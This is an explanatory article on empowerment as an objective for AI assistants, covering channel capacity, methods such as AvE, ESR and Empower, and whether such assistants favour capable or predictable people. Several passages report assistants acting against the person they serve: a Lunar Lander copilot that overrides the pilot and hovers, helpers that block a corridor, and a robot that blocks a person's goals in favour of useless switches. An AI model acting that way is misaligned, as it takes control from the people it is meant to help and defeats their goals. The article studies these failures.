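# Which Humans an Empowerment-Maximizing Assistant Favors

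## What it means to empower a person without knowing their goals

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Researchers first used it to give simulated creatures and robots a reason to act when they had no task. Some now propose it as the objective of an AI assistant. The assistant acts so that a person's choices, whatever they are, make more difference to the future. It doesn't need to know or estimate the person's goals. It does need an exact rule for measuring control, and different rules lead it to help different people.

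*AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals from behavior mistakenly settles on B and opens the wrong door. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C, which lead to different places, so the person can go to either without the robot having to find out which they want. Opening the other two would not raise the person's empowerment, because door D leads to the same place as C and door A is too small for the person.

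With every door shut, the person can end up in only one place. Opening C raises the number of places they can reach to two, and opening B as well raises it to three. Opening D or A after that leaves the number at three. But a child might fit through A, and if A led somewhere new, the child could reach four places. By opening A, the robot would then increase the child's control but not the first person's.

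### Control measured in bits

Counting places works for the doors because each choice always has the same result. Most actions have less predictable results, so researchers borrow two quantities from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect lines. They treat the person's action as the message sent and the later state of the world as the message received.

The mutual information between an action A and a later state S′ is how much, on average, someone learns about A from seeing only S′. It is given by I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A), where H(S′) is the entropy of the later state, meaning the uncertainty about it before anyone knows the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains after they know it. If the later state would have been the same whatever the person did, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

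This quantity depends on how the person happens to behave. Someone who always presses the left button sends no information, even if the right button works perfectly well. Channel capacity removes the dependence: it is the largest mutual information that any pattern of behavior could produce. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, adopted it as the definition of empowerment:

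E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The current state is s, A is now a sequence of actions over some fixed number of steps, and the maximum runs over every probability distribution p(a) on those sequences. The distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to score the state, and nobody has to act according to it. The formula scores the options a person has, whether or not they use them. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates this with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. An assistant cannot choose the person's actions, but it can raise the score by changing which actions lead to which states, for example by opening a door.

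When each action has only one possible result, empowerment depends only on the number of outcomes the person can reach. Knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) remains. That entropy is largest when the person picks among the reachable outcomes with equal probability, and for k outcomes it is then log₂ k bits. Two reachable outcomes give one bit, eight give three, and the three places in the door example give about 1.58. A hundred actions that all have the same result give zero bits.

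Empowerment is lower when a person's control is less reliable. Suppose each of two buttons produces its own outcome nine times in ten and the other button's outcome the rest of the time. The person still has two buttons and two possible outcomes, but the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. An assistant can therefore raise the score either by making an existing option more reliable or by adding a new one.

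Whoever specifies the problem decides what counts as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an open grid where at each step it could stay put or move to one of four neighboring cells. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. An immovable box nearby lowers the figure to as little as 5.86, because it blocks some paths. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79, because the agent then also controls where the box ends up. If the agent's sensors leave out the pushable box, the figure returns to 5.93 everywhere, even though the physical situation is the same.

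The formula also does not measure whether an outcome matters to anyone. A control panel that sets a wall to any of 1,024 colors gives its user 10 bits, while one that opens the way to any of four rooms gives only 2, though the rooms may hold everything the user could need. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that the panel that maximizes empowerment can offer unbounded influence over things irrelevant to every candidate goal, while another panel that lets the person attain all of those goals scores arbitrarily worse. Two later measures alter the classic one. Effective empowerment uses the person's actual behavior instead of the maximum, and goal-attainment power adds up how reliably the person could reach each of many possible goals.

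### Why leave the goals out

The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant estimates what the person wants and acts on the estimate. Its standard mathematical form is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward at each step. The reward depends on a parameter θ, standing for the person's goal, that only the human observes. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and revises it as it watches the human act. Because the two share one reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though the rules don't specify either behavior. A good solution maximizes the reward the person cares about, which is not part of an empowerment objective.

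Inferring a person's goals becomes a problem when the robot's model of the person is wrong. The robot needs a list of candidate goals, which may not include the true one, and a model of how people act on their goals, which people do not reliably follow. According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), people may act suboptimally with respect to their stated goals, may not know their goals, or may change their minds. The paper compares a good assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make consequential choices rather than picking the best outcome for the child. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) raises the deeper objection that an assistance game presupposes a true utility function which the robot could in principle identify, and that human goals may not be like that.

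*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example of how badly acting on a confident guess can go. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, X or Y. Two blocks are already stacked. To build X, the next block has to go at the side. To build Y, one block must go at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants X and puts a block at the side. The robot takes this as only weak evidence for X, since someone building Y would make the same move half the time. If the robot's initial probability for X was b, its new probability is 2b/(1 + b), so a starting value of 0.3 rises only to about 0.46. The robot still thinks Y is likelier, so it puts the last block on top and completes Y. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have completed Y by placing one at the side. Whenever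 b is below one third, the person has no move that prevents the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also propose a remedy that still relies on goal inference. Their robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to be understood. Under this assumption, a person who wanted Y would put a block on top, because that move rules out X, so a block at the side must mean X. They prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step for a certain class of games. They describe the resulting robot as maximally empowering because the person can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot's initial beliefs. A robot that infers goals can thus leave a person with considerable control, provided it stays responsive to what the person does.

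Assistants can now infer goals from a far larger set of possibilities, which weakens the older objection that inference breaks down when there are too many goals. Earlier work on assistance games had used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-based environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goal structures. When it helped a simulated person build houses absent from its training, that person's building actions fell from about 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed rose from roughly 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions. However, the houses had a regular structure that the assistant could learn, and each goal stayed fixed for the whole session. Laidlaw and colleagues also stress that the method depends on an accurate model of human behavior. The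 case for leaving goals out now rests less on their number and more on goals that change, goals nobody thought to include, and people who behave differently from the model.

### From an agent's own options to someone else's

The idea of an assistant that empowers another party came fairly late. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single quantity that could guide any organism or robot without a designer tailoring it to the task. In their examples, Othello players do better when they keep more moves available, high-status chimpanzees have more choice of mates, and people with money can do more things. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv named two ways for an agent to raise its own score. It can move to a part of the world where its actions have more dependable effects, or it can acquire better sensors and limbs. They summed up the principle as "everything else being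 equal, keep your options open." The quantity began as a formal account of why creatures seek power for themselves, and it doesn't include how they get that power or from whom.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes that a robot choose actions that raise the *human's* empowerment, meaning the channel capacity between the human's actions and the human's later perceptions. This is meant to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, and which presuppose that a robot can interpret words like "harm." In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. When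 the person is too far from the beam to cross it soon, the robot does not increase the person's empowerment by blocking it.

That last detail comes from the time horizon, the number of future steps the formula covers, which Salge and Polani call a critical limitation. A robot with a short horizon would stop a bullet, but it would also oppose a rule that restricts people now to prevent damage years later. In another of their simulations, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes close, so a nearby person controls the robot's position and the robot does not. They concluded that control over a shared variable is a limited resource, because if one agent has all of it, the other has none. They used this to argue that robots should not take control from humans. The same limit applies to two humans who share a thermostat or a budget. Salge and Polani's scenarios had only one human, and they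 left empowerment among several interacting agents for later work.

### More capable and more empowerable

When several people are present, an empowerment-maximizing assistant acts wherever its score rises most. If the score covers one person's power, the assistant works for that person, and its effects on anyone else are incidental. If the score covers several people, the assistant helps whoever's power adds most to the total. The worry is that this steadily moves control toward people who already have plenty of it or who are easy to help.

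A *more capable* person already has more power or can do more with the same means, while a *more empowerable* person gains more power per unit of help. Suppose an assistant has one hour to help either Ana or Ben, and it maximizes the sum of their power in bits. Ana can reliably bring about 1,024 outcomes, which is 10 bits, and Ben can bring about two, which is 1 bit. If the hour gives either of them two extra outcomes, Ben gains 1 bit and Ana gains about 0.003, so the assistant helps Ben. Now suppose the hour goes into setting up a tool that multiplies what a skilled user can do. Ana's outcomes would quadruple, a gain of 2 bits, while Ben, who can barely work the tool, would go from two outcomes to three and gain 0.58 bits, so the assistant helps Ana. Ana is more capable than Ben in both cases but more empowerable only in the second.

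The first result comes from the logarithm, which makes each additional outcome worth less to someone who already has many, so the classic measure mildly favors people with few options. But every doubling counts equally, whether from two outcomes to four or from a thousand to two thousand, so this preference disappears when help multiplies what people can already do. A robot assistant may also treat people with equal power differently. Two people may each be stuck in a room with no way out, one behind a door the assistant can open in a second and the other at the foot of a staircase that would take it a week to fit with a ramp. Both start at zero bits, but the assistant helps the person behind the door first.

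## Building an assistant that empowers one user

Researchers can compute channel capacity exactly only in small, simple worlds. To train an assistant on it, they need an estimate, which requires some description of what the person can do or tends to do. The first method, from 2020, modeled the person as acting at random. Later methods used the person's observed actions. The choice of description affects which people the assistant helps, even when it serves only one person at a time.

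### Random actions as a stand-in for the person

AvE uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to prefer those that earn a higher numerical reward. Du and colleagues added one term to that reward:

R = R_original + c_emp · E_human

R_original covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human estimates the person's empowerment in the current state, and the weight c_emp sets how much that estimate counts.

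In a small grid, they estimated E_human by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. Counting doesn't work for continuous motion, where no two end states are exactly alike, so there they simulated a few random sequences and measured the variance of the end points. This proxy assumes that noise is small and about the same everywhere. Otherwise, a windy spot where things scatter whatever the person does would look like a place where the person has a lot of control. Neither estimate uses information about how the person behaves, so an expert and a beginner in the same position get the same score.

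Du and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated person whom heavy blocks had walled in. The robot could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. They compared it with a robot that inferred the goal from the person's moves, over 100 trials with random goals. These are the results for a person trapped in the center of the grid:

| Robot | Person reached the goal | Average steps, successful trials only |
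|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, true one missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, counting end states | 100% | 4.8 |
| Empowerment, variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new information, and both stayed there until time ran out. The empowerment robot did not rely on a list of possible goals, which could be wrong, but it helped more slowly. Its advantage was also smaller when the person started in a corner, where goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time even with a large or wrong list. Du and colleagues concluded that goal inference is the better method when the list is short and correct.

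### Which pilots gained

Their second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a pilot fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. A copilot program could override the pilot's commands when it judged them much worse than the best alternative. It earned reward for landing at the right site but could not see the site, and had to rely on the pilot's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues trained copilots with and without the empowerment term and paired them with four simulated pilots. Each was a damaged version of a competent one. The figures are percentages of successful landings, using the best copilot for each pilot:

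| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without the term | Copilot with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy: takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sensor: steers toward the site but never fires the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| No-op: does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy: repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |

The noisy and laggy pilots were about equally good alone, but the empowerment term added 22 points for the noisy pilot and subtracted one for the laggy pilot. The term's benefit therefore depended more on the kind of mistake a pilot made than on how well it flew alone. This is probably because the term trained the copilot to steady the craft, which gives a pilot time to undo a wrong command. Even without the term, the copilot had found a way to help the laggy pilot. The no-op pilot gained little, probably because it never steers and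 so has little use for a steadier craft.

These results are less informative about whether the method favors capable people. The undamaged pilot landed 58.2% of the time without a copilot, but Du and colleagues gave no figure for it with one, so the most capable pilot is missing from the comparison. Each copilot also worked with one pilot at a time, so it never had to choose between helping a good pilot and helping a bad one.

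Twenty people then played the game with both copilots, in a balanced order and without knowing how the two differed. On average, they landed successfully 17% of the time without the empowerment term and 33% with it. With it, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the term and 3.6 without, but this difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Some participants said the copilot gave them more stability but less command of the side thrusters.

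The weight on the empowerment term had to be small. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which made landing impossible. A hovering craft can still move in any direction, so it has far more options than a landed one, even though landing is the goal of the game.

### When the person wants fewer options

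Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, ran into the same problem with a different measure. AvE needs a simulator in which to try out the person's possible actions. They wanted a helper that could learn by watching another agent, which they called the leader, and they proposed three ways to score the leader's choice:

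- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the uncertainty about where the leader will be after n steps, given how it actually behaves.
- *Immediate choice* is the uncertainty about the leader's very next action.

They assumed that the leader is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it takes better actions more often but not always.

Entropic choice keeps the first term of the mutual information, H(S′), and drops the second, H(S′ | A). The two measures agree when every action has only one possible result. Otherwise, entropic choice counts random variation in outcomes as control, so someone sliding down an icy slope can score well. Immediate choice is high when the leader has several moves that look about equally good, and low when one move is clearly best. A helper that maximizes it can therefore lose reward by making one path much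 better than the rest, even though a person with a definite goal would want that help.

In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid tests, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a narrow corridor and could get it without help. A helper with a short horizon and a lot of weight on later rewards blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside. With a longer horizon, the helper stayed out of the way. In another test, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader, which it did only with a longer horizon or more weight on later rewards. AvE was just as sensitive to its horizon. Across horizons of 1 to 12 steps, it opened the door only at 2 to 5 steps and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2, so only a 2-step horizon passed both tests.

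A designer can find that setting in a grid where the apple is in plain view. With a real person, the designer doesn't know which goal the person would give up options to reach. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child, which will leave them fewer options for travel. Nobody wants an assistant that stops them from having children. Objectives of this kind serve people worst when they want to commit to one thing and give up others.

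The choice measures did well in games where the leader benefits from having more options. In a foraging game, two agents could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it. A helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice became about as useful as one rewarded for apples. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader better than helpers rewarded directly for keeping it from being caught. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the choice score gives feedback at every step, while the direct reward mostly arrives when someone catches the leader. The helpers protected the leader by blocking the pursuers, whose choices did not count toward the helpers' reward. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), earlier work on assistance without goals either studied one assistant with one user or, as here, treated other parties as adversaries.

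Franzmeyer and colleagues ran one small test with two consumers. In each round, a helper received one unit each of goods X, Y and Z and divided them between the consumers. One consumer wanted X or Y and the other wanted Y or Z, so they competed only for Y. When the helper maximized their choice, about 7% to 8% of their attempts to consume failed. The failure rate was 8% with a helper trained on their actual preferences and 34% with one that handed out goods at random. These rates are averages over both consumers, so they don't show whether one had most of the failures.

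### Learning from what the person does

AvE's random sequences become less useful as a world gets more complicated, because most of them lead nowhere interesting. In 2024 *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR, which estimates effective empowerment from recorded behavior. It adds up the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state over the whole interaction, giving less weight to later steps. It works as follows:

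1. The person and the assistant act together. The program records each state, both parties' actions and the state some random number of steps later.
2. The program learns to turn three things into lists of numbers: the current state with both actions, the current state with only the assistant's action, and the later state. It does this by learning to pick out the later state that really followed each moment from a batch of states that followed other moments. Researchers call this contrastive learning.
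3. The program multiplies the first list by the list for a later state, entry by entry, and adds up the results. After training, the total shows how much likelier that later state is than usual, on a logarithmic scale and up to a constant. Doing the same with the second list gives the figure for someone who doesn't know the person's action.
4. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves log [P(later state | state, person's action) / P(later state | state)], again up to a constant. The assistant receives this as its reward.

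Suppose a person at a junction ends up in the kitchen one time in four. If turning left always leads to the kitchen, the ratio after a left turn is 4 and the reward is 2 bits. If the person would reach the kitchen just as often whichever way they turned, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The assistant needs to see the person's actions, but it doesn't need to know whether they wanted to go to the kitchen. It learns by trial and error alongside them.

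ESR matched AvE in a grid with two blocks and did much better with five, seven or ten, where AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random. The harder test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Neither test involved real people, and the assistant's partner in Overcooked was a simulated cook that imitated recorded play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.33 with ESR, 69.26 with a random assistant, 39.24 with an assistant that inferred the cook's reward, and 5.13 with AvE. ESR's gain over the random assistant was about a third in that kitchen, and about a fifth and two fifths in the other two.

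In one recorded episode, the trained assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was already nearly full. Helping with whatever the cook starts makes the cook's actions have more effect. This should also help a cook with a good plan more than a cook with a bad one, though the experiments didn't compare cooks of different ability.

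### A guarantee about the average goal

The same paper proved a link between effective empowerment and how well people achieve their goals:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

The person's reward J, averaged over possible goals, satisfies J ≥ (e/β)√E, where E is the effective empowerment, β measures how reliably the person picks better actions, and e is about 2.718. If an assistant produces a lot of empowerment, the average reward therefore cannot be very low. The result requires a long enough horizon, a world in which every state remains reachable, and a Boltzmann-rational person. It also assumes that goals are spread uniformly, so the person is equally likely to want any state.

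That last assumption makes the theorem a statement about an average. The paper allows the average to cover either one person's possible goals or many people with different goals. Suppose ten people each earn a reward of 0.5. If the assistant changes the world so that nine of them earn 0.6 and the tenth earns nothing, the average rises to 0.54. The theorem is satisfied at least as well as before, and it guarantees nothing for the tenth person.

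Real goals are not spread uniformly, either. More people want to get to the kitchen than to a particular floor tile. According to the paper, the argument in such cases needs a correction that favors the states people are more likely to want. This would bring back some of the information about goals that the method was meant not to need, and it would give less weight to a person with a rare goal than the uniform version does. The paper leaves the question of whose empowerment to maximize to the people who deploy such systems.

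These methods can also reward control that doesn't help a person reach any goal, like the control panel for wall colors. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot that maximizes capacity blocks all four of a person's possible goals, which would provide about 3.7 bits, and lets the person flip seven useless switches, which provide 9 bits over three steps. They argue that AvE, the choice measures and ESR can all have this problem when a world has more controllable details than goals. ESR is partly protected because it counts only what the person does, so switches the person leaves alone add nothing to it.

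Estimating empowerment has since become much more practical. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to seek its own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent learns a set of distinguishable skills, uses them to estimate how much control each state offers, and moves toward the states that offer the most. It began to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues measured its control only over the items it carried. Otherwise, it could have earned reward for controlling its own health precisely, which includes being able to lower it. Someone designing an assistant would likewise have to decide which kinds of the user's control to count.

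### Writing what the person would have written anyway

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then solves the wrong problem. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the parts that are easy to predict and to stop where the person has a real decision to make.

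The training needs only finished programs. The method cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of text was, given the text before it. It extends the stretch for as long as the probability of the whole stretch stays above 2^(−η), where the designer sets η. The assistant then learns to produce that stretch and stop. The language model isn't given the problem the program is meant to solve, so it can only estimate how the existing text tends to continue.

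This relates to empowerment because a person's next word can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about that word. Typing a predictable word therefore gives the person little control. But an unpredictable word doesn't always give them more. A variable's name may be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant will sometimes stop for a decision that doesn't matter.

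Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with language models playing the human programmer. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of problems with Empower. The best alternative assistant, trained to continue for a fixed 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), reached 7.0%. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, Empower reached 28.2% and the best alternative, an untrained assistant, reached 17.0%. The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained in the ordinary way, but in its detailed results the gain over the 20-token version ranges from about 31% to 191%, depending on which models work together, so 192% looks more like the best case. The comparison also doesn't include a programmer working alone.

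Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would rather use Empower. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and they were about half as long. People later deleted 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion from Empower and 12.91 from the other, probably in part because shorter suggestions leave less to delete. The published measures cover what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they solved more of the problem. The study is decent evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less, but weaker evidence that Empower gave them more control.

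### Whether predictable people get more help

Empower's rule for choosing training text suggests that some users will get more from it than others. In the study with real people, the threshold was a cumulative probability of 2^(−4), or one in sixteen. If a model gives each token one programmer writes a probability of 0.95, the assistant would get 54 tokens under this rule. It would get only 12 if another programmer's tokens each have a probability of 0.8. Ellis and colleagues apply the rule during training and not to live users, but an assistant that has learned it well should behave similarly. People who write in a common style would then have much more of their typing done for them.

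The training data may strengthen this effect. In the main simulations, Gemma-3-27B wrote the programs the assistants learned from and also played the programmer they assisted. The assistants had thus already learned the coding habits of the same user they later helped. A person whose code looks like a language model's would have a similar advantage over someone who works in an unusual style or on an unusual problem.

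There are good reasons to doubt that this favors the predictable person. Predictable typing is the least valuable part of programming, so saving more of it may not be worth much. The person who gets fewer suggestions also has fewer bad ones to read, which the participants seemed to like. Predictability is also not a reliable sign of ability. An expert may be predictable because they follow conventions closely, and a beginner because they copy standard examples.

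Nobody has tested the question directly. Ellis and colleagues did not report results separately for more and less predictable participants, and with only 18 people, doing so would not have shown much. A useful study would score each person's predictability while they work alone, then compare how much time the assistant saves them. The lunar lander results are a reason not to guess the answer for every assistant of this kind. In those results, the erratic pilot gained the most, and the copilot's empowerment score ignored the pilot's behavior.

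## Choosing a measure of power, and whether a person's skill counts

Suppose two people sit at identical control panels and one often hits the wrong button. They have the same options, but the other person gets what they want more often. Whether they have equal power depends partly on which measure the designer picks, and more on how the designer treats the wrong presses.

### What each measure needs to know about the person

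Channel capacity depends only on the actions available to a person and the results of each, so two people with the same actions in the same surroundings get the same score.

Calculating effective empowerment requires a record of the person's behavior. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a practical reason for using this measure: a program can collect samples of what the person does now, but not of what a more powerful person would do in their place. Effective empowerment can never exceed channel capacity, because channel capacity is the highest score over all patterns of behavior, including the person's actual one.

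The mutual information I(A; S′) also cannot exceed H(A), the entropy of the person's own actions, which is zero for someone who always does the same thing. Ellis and colleagues, whose method relies on this limit, derive it from I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′), where H(A | S′) is never negative.

The same result has a geometric form. Each action leads to its own probability distribution over later states, and the person's behavior determines the average of those distributions. Mutual information is the average distance between the individual distributions and that average. If someone only takes one action, its distribution is the average, so the distance is zero. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* equates mutual information with the distance from the average to the furthest distribution. That holds when the person mixes actions in the proportions that achieve channel capacity,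 but not in general, and real people have no reason to act in those proportions.

Goal-attainment power needs the most information. The designer supplies a list of goals the person might have and a model of how the person would behave given each goal. The assistant does not form a belief about which goal the person actually has.

### A score built from possible goals

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states in which the person has what they want. For each goal g, they define a capability C(g). It is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the average of C(g) at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. C(g) is therefore the chance that the person reaches the goal, reduced for delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that the person is sure to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.81. The capabilities then combine into one score for the human,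 h:

I_h = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum is over all the goals on the list, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. If we ignore delay, someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, as under the classic measure.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Those for C(g) leave several formulas possible, and they openly make a pragmatic choice of the simplest. The axioms for combining goals are more restrictive. In plain words, they are:

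- All goals on the list count alike.
- Power rises, without jumps, whenever a goal becomes more attainable.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations has no bearing on which situation gives more power.
- Adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing.
- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power.
- Delaying everything equally does not change which of two situations gives more power.
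- Power over unrelated things adds up. A lamp with two settings and a radio with four stations give 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

The first four axioms imply that the score depends on a sum with one term per goal. The preference for reliable goals makes each term grow faster as C(g) rises. The axiom about delay makes the terms powers of C(g), and the axiom about unrelated things gives the logarithm.

The preference for reliability affects what kind of help a person gets. Suppose a person has two possible goals, getting to the shop (capability 0.8) and getting to the hospital (0.5), and the assistant can raise either capability by 0.1. With ζ = 2, improving the trip to the shop adds 0.25 bits and improving the trip to the hospital adds 0.17, so the assistant improves the trip to the shop, which the person is already more capable of making. The first axiom prevents it from giving the hospital more weight.

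Because all goals count equally, the score also depends on which goals are listed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can contain many variations of one goal and few of another, which distorts the score. They offer an alternative that needs no list, in which every possible state is a goal. But then each of the 1,024 wall colors is a goal too, and the panel that sets them scores 10 bits again. Goal-attainment power therefore avoids rewarding trivial control only if someone has left the trivial goals off the list.

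### Why the exponent is two

The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1 but don't fix its value. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 for symmetry. They consider a single choice with k possible outcomes, each a goal. If the person can bring about any outcome for certain, the score is log₂ k. If the same outcome happens whatever the person does, the score is zero. If chance alone picks the outcome, with equal probabilities, each goal has a capability of 1/k and the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They interpret the first case as the person having all the power and the last as nature having all of it, so the two scores should be equally far from zero, which happens only when ζ is 2.

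Scores can be negative here because the list of goals leaves out the starting point. In the full version of the measure, every state belongs to some goal, so one goal is always already met and the score cannot fall below zero. That goal adds 1 to everyone's sum, which shrinks the differences between people's scores but does not change their ranking.

The symmetry argument isn't based on evidence about how much people mind unreliable options. The choice of the exponent ζ greatly affects the scores of less skilled people. Someone who succeeds three times in four at each of two goals scores 0.58 bits with ζ = 1, 0.17 with ζ = 2 and −0.25 with ζ = 3, while someone who always succeeds at both scores 1 bit in every case.

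### Several people at one fork

A path splits into two branches that lead to different places. The person who slips wants each branch equally often but ends up on the wrong one 25% of the time. The following scores are a worked example, not published results, and are calculated from the definitions with ζ = 2 and no discounting.

| Person | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
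|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, takes each branch half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable, always chooses left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slips 25% of the time, action recorded as the turn they intended | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Slips 25% of the time, action recorded as the turn they made | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

The person who always chooses left has no effective empowerment because their action has no entropy. An assistant trained on this measure would gain nothing by keeping the right-hand branch open for them. Someone who chooses left nine times in ten scores only 0.47 bits. The measure favors people whose behavior varies over people who have made up their minds, a difference that has little to do with skill.

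Pooled data can hide this. If half the people on the path always go left and the other half always go right, each person scores zero individually, but a program that learns from all their data together, without identifying individuals, would calculate 1 bit.

The person who always chooses left has a full bit of goal-attainment power because the model predicts that they would go right if they wanted to, but that prediction could be wrong. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a person who acts out of habit with some probability and otherwise tries, imperfectly, to reach their goal. If habit takes someone left half the time even when they want to go right, their capability for the right-hand goal is 0.5 and their power falls to 0.32 bits. If habit always takes them left, their power falls to zero. Watching the person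 go left every day doesn't show whether they do so from preference or habit.

### Where the slip goes

The last two rows of the table describe the same person. If the action is the turn they intended, the slip happens between the action and the result, so it counts as noise in the channel, like a faulty switch, and lowers the capacity. If the action is the turn they made, the result always matches the action, so the channel has no noise and the slip doesn't affect the capacity. The formula for channel capacity is the same in both cases, but skill affects the score only in the first. Where human error is counted therefore matters more than the choice between channel capacity and goal-attainment power, which differ by only 0.02 bits when the slip is part of the channel.

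Assistants usually record what people do, because they cannot observe what people intended. ESR works this way, so it treats a slip like any other choice. Someone who turns left or right completely at random would score a full bit of effective empowerment, as much as a reliable person who uses both branches, but the random person's goal-attainment power would be −1.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the effective empowerment of language models that play text games, browse websites and use software tools. Agents of different ability had the same options in the same environment, but the better agents mostly scored higher. When the models could not reason in writing before each move, their score fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in a grid puzzle and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.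 As the puzzles got larger, effective empowerment fell further below channel capacity, and the agents became less successful.

The relationship did not hold where the agents were very bad at the task. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of one model as a customer service agent. On airline requests, where the models succeeded about 30% of the time, the scores rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. On retail requests, where they succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands, and each produced a different error message, so their actions did affect what happened next, but only by changing which error they got.

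These agents are not people, and Song and colleagues measured them without training anything to raise the agents' scores. The results still help explain which behavior scores high on effective empowerment. A poor performer who repeats the same behavior gets a low score, while one who fails in many different ways can outscore someone more competent. A designer who uses this measure to compare human users would have to check which kind of error each person makes.

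### Longer menus

A less skilled person choosing between two options can make only one wrong choice, and each extra option adds another. Heitzig and Potham model this with a Boltzmann-rational person who chooses once from k options, each leading to a different final outcome. The person's skill, e^β, is how many times likelier they are to choose the option they want than any particular other option. Their chance of getting what they want is then e^β/(e^β + k − 1).

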